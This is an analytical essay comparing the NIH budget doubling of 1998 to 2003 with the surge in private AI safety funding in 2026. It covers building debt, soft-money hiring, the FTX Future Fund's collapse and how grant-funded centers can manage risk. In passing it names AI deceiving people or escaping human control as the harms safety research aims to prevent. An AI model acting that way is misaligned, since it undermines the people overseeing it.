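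Bienenstock and colleagues make this argument to show that the successful universities were even shorter of space than the average suggests, and that limiting repayment would harm them. The arithmetic is correct, but researchers in a crowded Boston laboratory can't use an empty one in another state. The less successful universities still have to pay for their buildings, and a policy that discouraged them from building might have helped them.

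NIH funding is concentrated, so the same building payment would be much larger relative to that funding at some medical schools than at others. According to *NIH funding trends to US medical schools from 2009 to 2018*, the top 50 of 123 medical schools received 83 percent of the $11.5 billion that NIH gave medical schools in 2009. The top ten averaged $342 million each, while the bottom 73 averaged about $27 million. The $6.5 million yearly payment on a $100 million building would equal about 2 percent of average NIH funding for the top ten schools and 24 percent for the bottom 73.

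The bottom 73 schools did not fall further behind the top 50 in those years. Funding per school rose by an average of 23.3 percent in the bottom group and 25.4 percent in the top group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Growth varied more by region, from 14 percent in the Northeast to 64 percent in the West.

There is little direct evidence of empty laboratories. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB, 2015) reported that a few institutions had underused facilities, but its source was the same NPR investigation that described Virginia. The federation, which lobbies for research funding, took a position between the two camps. It called the construction a reasonable response to the doubling but warned that more institutions would have underused buildings if budgets stayed flat.

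### Who carries the risk

Bienenstock and colleagues also defended the repayment system as a good bargain for the public. They argued that universities "take on all the financial risk" by constructing buildings and hiring scientists first, while the government pays only for the research it chooses to fund. In their view, because the government has no obligation to any building or researcher, it can support the best proposals wherever they come from. Alberts and colleagues accepted part of this argument, listing as an advantage that NIH supports facilities only after scientists have reviewed the research.

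Universities took a risk. Even a fully occupied building never recovered its cost, so the belief that the government would cover it was partly wishful thinking. Postdocs, technicians and professors without guaranteed salaries also carried part of the risk. FASEB adds that the cost of idle buildings can raise overhead rates, which leaves NIH with less money for research.

The reply explicitly leaves out the size of the workforce, where the critics' evidence is strongest. By 2006 the number of NIH applicants had grown much faster than the number of grants. Universities could have had the right amount of floor space and still have hired too many people to depend on NIH.

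Critics and defenders also disagree about how the competition affects research. Alberts called the outcome partly a lottery, because reviewers can't reliably distinguish among so many good proposals. Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, a review of economic research on NIH, cites a 2015 study by Li and Agha that found that better review scores predicted more publications, citations and patents. A reanalysis by Fang and colleagues found that the scores were less informative near the stricter cutoffs of recent years, the range Alberts had in mind. Some evidence also supports the claim that insecure funding makes scientists cautious. Greenblatt and Azoulay found that NIH was less likely to renew grants for risky work, especially grants held by new investigators.

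### How much the doubling caused

Between 1988 and 1998, universities' biological and medical space grew by an average of 2.7 percent a year. If that pace had continued, they would have had 79 million square feet of it in 2011. They had 90 million, so about a third of the space they added after 1998 was above the earlier trend.

How much of the added space was above trend depends on which earlier years are used to set it. From 1992 to 1998, space grew only 1.8 percent a year. At that rate it would have reached 71 million square feet in 2011, which puts more than half of the added space above trend. Neither figure isolates the doubling's effect, because other causes could have raised construction after 1998 and NIH's budget had also been growing before then.

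The timing does suggest that the doubling had a large influence. FASEB calculates that planned spending on new biomedical buildings rose by 133 percent after inflation between 1998–99 and 2002–03. Several other causes probably contributed:

- Borrowing became cheaper as US interest rates fell after 2000. A drop from 6 to 5 percent reduces the yearly payment on a 30-year loan by about 10 percent, which helps but would not make an unaffordable building affordable.
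- Donors gave large sums for buildings. Bourne had heard that most prefer a building with their name on it to a professorship, but a fundraiser at Johns Hopkins told *Science* the opposite. Bourne suspected that university leaders had often asked for construction money themselves because they expected NIH to keep growing.
- New medical schools opened to relieve a predicted shortage of doctors, and added laboratories in the hope of attracting biotechnology companies. Bourne and Bienenstock's group both mention them.
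- Rankings reward size. FASEB notes that *U.S. News and World Report* counted a medical school's total NIH grants in its research ranking, and a school needs space to win more of them.

Biodefense accounts for little of the construction. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the government helped pay for high-security laboratories at several universities. But all federal funding combined covered only about $800 million of the $13.4 billion of research construction that universities started from 2002 to 2005.

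Cuts in state funding for higher education came too late to explain the boom. FASEB's *Sustaining Discovery* (2015) dates them to 2008–2013. The cuts did leave public universities with less money of their own to spend on laboratories that had lost their grants.

Hiring on soft money also began before the doubling, though the doubling may have sped it up. In 1999, about a quarter of medical schools with tenure systems already offered basic scientists tenure without a salary guarantee.

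Studies that compare places or fields by their exposure to NIH growth come closer to isolating its effect. *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2014) used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of federal money from other reasons a university's research might grow. It estimated that each extra federal dollar during the doubling brought in another $0.26 of research support from other sources, with a stronger effect at universities that had done less research in the past. An earlier version, *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* (2009), estimated the average at $0.33 and suggested that outside funders treat a federal grant as a sign of quality.

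This result can support either side, depending on who supplied the money. If companies and charities did, the doubling helped weaker universities broaden their income. But if the universities supplied much of it themselves, those with the least experience of winning grants were stretching their budgets the furthest. The consequences are very different in each case once federal money stops growing.

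The best comparison for staff is by Hur and colleagues, who found that biomedical postdocs stayed longer in temporary posts than postdocs in fields less dependent on NIH. They treat the doubling as a surprise, which is reasonable for a postdoc in 1997 but less convincing for a university president, since the Senate had endorsed a five-year doubling that year.

### What the extra money bought

The doubling clearly paid for more grants and encouraged universities to build more laboratories. Its effects on knowledge and health are harder to estimate because most studies examine NIH funding in general rather than the doubling itself.

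A 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues, which Sampat reviews, estimates how NIH funding affects private patenting by using a quirk in how NIH makes awards. Each institute funds applications in order of score until its money runs out, so some research areas receive windfalls for reasons unrelated to their promise. Each extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more patents by private companies, about half of them for diseases outside the funding institute's main area. From 1999 to 2003, NIH received $35.9 billion more than it would have at its 1998 budget. At the study's rate, that would mean roughly 8,000 more patents. This estimate is crude, since money that arrives quickly may produce less per dollar than the average.

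Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat (2025) examined which drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 depended on research that NIH would not have funded if its budget had been 40 percent smaller. They had the administration's proposed budget cut in mind, but a 40 percent cut would also return NIH's real budget almost exactly from its 2003 level to its 1998 level. For 51 percent of the drugs, a patent cited at least one publication from a grant that NIH would not have made. For about 12 percent, a quarter of the cited publications came from such grants.

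Many of those drugs would probably exist anyway, because one missing publication rarely prevents a discovery and other funders might have paid for the work. But the study shows that grants with weaker scores, the kind a larger budget adds, contribute to research that companies use, which is evidence against the idea that the extra money went mainly to worthless projects.

Estimates of how many more scientific papers federal research funding produces vary widely. Payne and Siow compared universities whose alumni sat on important congressional spending committees with other universities. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* reports that they found another $1 million of federal money led to about 10 more papers, with no increase in citations per paper. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) reports that Jacob and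 Lefgren found an NIH grant led to only about one more paper over five years. A typical new R01 grant in 2003 was worth about $1.4 million over four years, so Payne and Siow's estimate would predict about 14 more papers per grant.

One likely reason for the gap is that scientists who narrowly miss a grant often find money elsewhere or succeed on their next attempt. Their laboratories keep publishing, so the difference in publications between winners and losers is small. The first estimate avoids this problem because it covers whole universities, but it relies on a weak link between alumni in Congress and research money.

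*Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018), a working paper, addresses the doubling more directly, and its results are unfavorable. It matched scientists who won their first R01 with similar scientists who had not yet won one, once before the doubling and once near its end, 14,547 people in all. The benefit of winning was smaller for the later group. Relative to the earlier comparison, later winners published 14 percent fewer papers over five years, received 16 percent fewer citations and produced work that was 9 percent less novel. The decline was largest among the most capable scientists, who seemed to choose safer projects.

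Lerchenmueller concludes that plentiful money made scientists less ambitious, but they may instead have become cautious because renewals were becoming scarce. Scientists who won a first grant near the end of the doubling did much of their next five years' work after 2003, when that scarcity was setting in. The comparison scientists may also have had more money from other sources by then, which would make winning an R01 look less valuable even if everyone was publishing more.

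Counting patents and papers misses much of what NIH is meant to achieve. Sampat points out that a new drug does not necessarily improve health, that most drug studies cover only small-molecule medicines, and that researchers still need to check how well citations track real influence. In an earlier article on proposals to double the budget again, Sampat called the effects of the first doubling "mixed" and urged Congress to fund experiments and evaluation along with any budget increase.

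## What the record means for institutions growing on temporary AI safety funding

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research, expects to commit about six times as much money in 2026 as it did in 2024. This research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by deceiving people or escaping human control. Universities and nonprofits are hiring on grants that often last only one to three years. Public documents show no sign that these institutions have borrowed heavily to build, and many of their researchers could find work at AI companies. But the institutions rely on very few funders, and one large funder collapsed within days in 2022.

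### Who pays for AI safety research in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training more than doubled in one year, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. NIH's budget took five years to double. The two are not quite comparable, because Coefficient Giving's figures include the full value of each grant, which grantees will spend over several years.

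*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what the main private funders give. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, and some money may be counted more than once.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
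| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because the bulletin counts a wider range of grants. Coefficient accounts for 57 percent of the expected 2026 total in the table. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so the amount in its row depends on decisions those donors could change.

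Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, concentrates on academic research. Its 27 AI safety grants in 2025 averaged about $370,000 each, enough to pay two or three researchers for a year.

Governments give less. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund, launched in 2025, that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. In its February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government reported that OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million and said it expected to open a second round. The institute has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A university that had hired someone in anticipation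 of the second round would now have to find the salary elsewhere.

The AI safety grants with published terms generally run for one to three years, whereas an NIH R01 grant lasts three to five. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. For work on AI governance, Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* offered grants that typically ran for one or two years, at $200,000 to $2 million a year.

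### Money that depends on AI company shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, lists $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away $41 million that year. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

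Only some of that money is for AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the foundation's program on "AI resilience", wrote that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models, and Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* does not break down the sum by area. The foundation also expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and disease research "in the years ahead", but it gives no dates that a research center could plan around.

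A fall in OpenAI's share price would not necessarily stop these grants, since $1 billion is only 0.6 percent of the foundation's assets. Larger plans are at greater risk because the foundation owns little besides OpenAI shares and has to turn them into cash to make grants.

Individual shareholders may give much more. Stripe's Nan Ransohoff estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, used that estimate in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for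 themselves.

The money may also arrive slowly. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and vet projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

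Coefficient wants its grantees to grow before the new donors arrive. It encourages them to consider higher salaries and larger computing budgets, arguing that organizations need time to hire and plan. It acknowledges that the amount and timing of the new money are unclear, and that some organizations should not expand. Medical schools in 2003 also expanded ahead of money they only expected to receive, but they did so on their own initiative and partly with borrowed funds, while Coefficient is at least paying for the first few years of the growth it recommends.

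### What the grantees have taken on

Staff are the largest visible commitment. Resolution, a new nonprofit under the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, received Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant so far. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. Coefficient is its only funder at the start, but Resolution plans to raise money from a mix of sources once it has results.

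Making part of the grant conditional is a sensible precaution, because Resolution does not have to find a use for the full $160 million if it hires more slowly than planned. The condition controls how fast Resolution grows, but it does not help Resolution pay its staff after the grant ends.

Some grantees have grown very quickly. Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 and later merged with Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Redwood received $36 million in November 2025 and was recommended for about twice as much within a year. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, raised its money from a wider range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among them.

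The university grants with published amounts are mostly much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $775,000 for a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and $100,000 for a short course there on testing AI systems for weaknesses. One exception is an initial grant of $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after first discussing it.

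Training programs create a less visible commitment, because the people who complete them will look for jobs. OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and offers stipends and access to its models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Fellows will enter the job market within months, much sooner than the PhD students who enrolled during the NIH doubling did.

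None of these announcements gives the length of a lease, a notice period or a computing contract, so outsiders can't calculate what the organizations would owe if their grants ended. These terms matter more than the size of the budget. A center that rents computing by the hour can stop within a day, while one that has bought machines or reserved capacity for three years has made a commitment that is harder to reverse, more like a university's commitment to a new building.

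### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100 million and possibly $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Fortune (2022) put the total awarded by September 1 at $160 million. The money went to several fields, and one of the larger awards, $10 million, supported a startup's work on a Covid vaccine.

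The fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had committed to (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The totals above do not separate money already paid from money still owed, so the size of the shortfall is unclear.

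The collapse also affected grants from Bankman-Fried's other charities. A related foundation put on hold two payments that the news organization ProPublica had expected in April 2023 and April 2024. ProPublica's leaders told their staff that they would keep the team it had hired and pay for the work from other resources. A new research group with a single grant could not do the same, because it would lack the many donors that an established newsroom has.

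Grantees also had to worry about money they had already spent. According to a summary of *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022), comments on the resignation letter raised the possibility of "clawbacks", or demands for repayment. Under US bankruptcy law, the managers of a failed company can try to recover gifts that it made while insolvent in the two years before it filed. The Future Fund was nine months old, so all its grants fell within that period. In 2023, Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that ran several projects in the effective altruism movement, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

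Scientists who failed to renew an R01 after 2003 could keep what NIH had already paid them, and they usually had warning that their funding would end. The 2025 grant terminations were as sudden as the FTX collapse, but Harvard could recover its money in court. FTX grantees had no solvent funder to sue and might have had to pay money back. Fraud on the scale of FTX's is rare among charitable funders, so the collapse is better evidence of how severe such losses can be than of how often they happen.

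### How the two expansions compare

| | Medical schools in the doubling | AI safety institutions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary guarantees | Only 7 of 119 schools guaranteed basic scientists' whole salary if they had tenure | Nonprofits rarely offer tenure; contract terms mostly private |
| Debt | Schools expected average building payments to nearly double from 2003 to 2008 | No large building loans announced |
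| Overhead | Negotiated rates often above 50% | Foundations often pay 10–15% |
| Main funder | NIH | Coefficient, with over half of expected private funding |
| Payment of existing grants | NIH paid 98–99% | Varies by funder; FTX stopped within days |
| Other employers | Drug and biotechnology companies | AI companies, some of which pay far more |

AI safety funding most resembles the NIH doubling in how institutions use it for salaries. In both cases, they hired people for work they expected to continue, with money that would last only a few years. The accelerator model also applies to both, so hiring will fall once funding levels off, even if no donor gives less.

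The comparison with the NIH doubling is weakest for buildings. Suppose a university borrows $100 million for an AI research building on the terms used earlier, with a yearly payment of $6.5 million. If its funders pay overhead at 15 percent of direct costs, its scientists would need grants with $43 million a year in direct costs to cover the loan, with nothing left for administration or heating. Redwood, one of the best-funded groups in the field, will receive about $35 million a year. Alberts and Bourne complained that federal rules rewarded universities for building, but philanthropic grants offer almost no such reward, which makes a building boom less likely. A university that built anyway would bear nearly the whole cost itself, without the government repayment that medical schools could count on.

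AI research also needs less specialized space. A medical laboratory requires fume hoods, animal rooms and special ventilation, whereas many AI safety researchers work at a desk and use computers in someone else's data center. If a research center closes, another tenant can take over its offices.

AI safety researchers who lose a grant may also have better prospects than biologists did. Tham and colleagues found that a funding gap lowered the later earnings of laboratory staff, but an engineer who leaves an AI safety nonprofit may well earn more at an AI company. Even Resolution, which pays unusually well, does not try to match the equity the leading companies offer. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

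AI researchers can leave as soon as their funding looks uncertain, which is a disadvantage for the institution. Biomedical postdocs often stayed through uncertain renewals because they had few alternatives. Specialists in policy or philosophy, and the administrators who support them, may find company jobs harder to get than AI researchers do. The public also loses an independent tester if a researcher who tested AI systems goes to work for the company that makes them.

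The two forms of protection, new donors and company jobs, could also fail at the same time. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations. If their shares fell sharply, donors would have less to give and the companies would probably hire fewer people. Research funding and company jobs were less closely linked during the doubling, because drug companies did not finance NIH. Moskovitz and Tuna's money comes from an earlier technology company, which reduces the risk but does not remove it, because technology shares often fall together.

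Private funding is also harder to predict than the NIH budget, which Congress debates in public. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends global health charities, says it did not expect Coefficient Giving's support to continue past 2025. Coefficient then promised $175 million for 2026 and in July raised it to $1 billion. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that Coefficient said the increase could be a one-off surge. GiveWell had worked with Coefficient since its beginning and was still wrong about whether the money would continue, so a new AI safety center is unlikely to forecast better.

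### A center that loses half its grants

Suppose a hypothetical university center has an annual payroll of $5 million. Grants pay $4 million of it, and the university pays the rest. The center also has $1 million in savings. If funders do not renew half of the grant money, the center would lose $2 million a year, and its savings would cover that loss for six months.

| Share of grant money not renewed | Loss per year | How long the reserve lasts |
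|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $1 million | 12 months |
| One half | $2 million | 6 months |
| All | $4 million | 3 months |

The table assumes that the center keeps everyone on. If it gives three months' notice on the day it loses half of its grants, it spends $500,000 on the salaries those grants paid and keeps the other $500,000. If it waits four months, hoping for a new grant, before it gives notice, it will need almost $1.2 million, more than it has. The center therefore has to decide within three months whether to dismiss people, even though the reserve would cover those salaries for six.

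Losing overhead payments shortens the time further. At an overhead rate of 15 percent, a university that loses $2 million a year in grant money for salaries also loses $300,000 a year toward shared expenses. If the center has to replace that as well, the reserve lasts about five months.

Six months may still be enough to find another private funder. Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, far less than an NIH renewal takes. But funders made these fast decisions during a boom, and every group that lost the same funder would be applying at the same time.

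### What a growing institution can do about it

Some of the remedies come from earlier writing on the doubling. Alberts and Bourne wanted institutions to pay more of their scientists' salaries themselves, Freeman and Van Reenen favored slower growth, and Gomez Diaz and colleagues simulated a savings fund at NIH. Their advice concerned biomedical research and was mostly addressed to the government, so applying it to AI safety centers is an inference. The advice below on grant dates, rented space, recruits and rivals is also inferred from what happened to universities after 2003.

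A center can start by avoiding commitments that last longer than their funding. Medical schools that borrowed to build did the opposite. If the hypothetical center has a two-year grant, it can use the grant for two-year contracts and fund permanent posts only from the university's $1 million. Alberts and Bourne recommended something close to this. It makes recruitment harder, because a strong researcher may prefer a permanent job at a company or ask for higher pay to accept the risk.

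Where possible, grants should end in different years. Tham and colleagues found that a second R01 protected laboratory staff from funding gaps. If the invented center had four grants of $1 million a year that ended one at a time, only $1 million would be at risk in any year, and the reserve would last 12 months instead of three. Many AI safety groups received large grants in 2026 and will seek renewals in 2028 or 2029, often from the same funder. They could ask for a decision a year before the money runs out, or for a small extension that moves the end date.

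More grants mean more applications and reports, a burden that Krugman and Bayingana's interviewees knew well. Several grants from one funder protect a center if an application fails, but not if the funder collapses, as FTX did. A center would need several funders to guard against that, and there may not be enough of them. Schmidt Sciences' entire expected AI safety budget for 2026 would pay the grant-funded salaries of only five such centers.

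Reserves serve the same purpose as bridge funding, which after 2003 was often too small to keep a laboratory's staff. The hypothetical center's $1 million reserve could instead have employed five researchers for a year at $200,000 each, so saving it means giving up their work. Some funders dislike giving money that will sit in a bank, so a center may have to build its reserve from unrestricted gifts. It should keep the reserve in its own name, since a university short of cash might otherwise spend it on something else.

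The FTX case also suggests that a center should get legal advice before spending money already received from a funder that looks likely to fail. A claim for repayment of $1 million would use up the center's whole reserve just as the grant payments stopped.

Renting space avoids years of planning and construction and the kind of debt that troubled Harvard Medical School. Renting may cost more than owning over 20 years, and landlords often want leases of several years. If the center rents offices for $500,000 a year and its grants end with three years left on the lease, it owes $1.5 million unless it can find another tenant. Paying a little more for the right to leave early could be worthwhile. For the same reasons, renting computing makes more sense than buying it until the center has steady use for the machines.

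Recruits should know who bears the risk. After 2003, the losses fell mainly on postdocs and technicians, who had little influence over the decision to expand. A job offer can state which grant pays the salary, when that grant ends, how much notice the employee will get and whether the university will cover a gap in funding. Some candidates will decline, particularly those with families or visas that depend on the job, but that is better than learning the terms when the grant runs out.

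Centers would also benefit from knowing what similar centers are planning. The medical schools' forecasts in 2006 were individually reasonable but could not all come true. If 20 AI safety centers each plan to double on Coefficient's next round of grants, they have the same problem. Rivals may be unwilling to share their plans, and competing employers that exchange salary information can break antitrust law. A large funder could better collect this information by asking its grantees for their plans and publishing the total.

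### If the work is urgent

Following this advice would slow growth, and growing too slowly may be a worse mistake than growing too fast. Coefficient Giving argues that AI that could transform society may arrive within the next few years, so money received now is worth more than money received in two years. Medical research in 2003 had no comparable deadline. If the argument is right, a center that grows quickly and shrinks later may do more good than one that grows steadily.

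Suppose a center can fund 20 researcher-years. It can employ ten people for two years or four people for five. If each year's work is worth 30 percent less than the previous year's, because more of the important decisions about AI have already been made, the ten people produce the equivalent of 17 first-year researcher-years and the four produce about 11. Hiring ten people yields about 50 percent more value, even though all ten are out of work after two years.

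Much of that advantage depends on the center hiring ten good people at once. If recruitment and training take half of their first year, their output falls to 12, only slightly above the slower plan's 11. Freeman and Van Reenen expected disruption to rise faster than the rate of growth, which supports the lower figure. A center whose founders already have a team in mind should give more weight to the higher figure.

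A center can act quickly without making long commitments. It could hire the ten researchers on two-year contracts, rent their offices and computers, and set aside three months of pay for each. At $200,000 a year per researcher, the reserve would be $500,000, an eighth of the $4 million in salaries over the two years.
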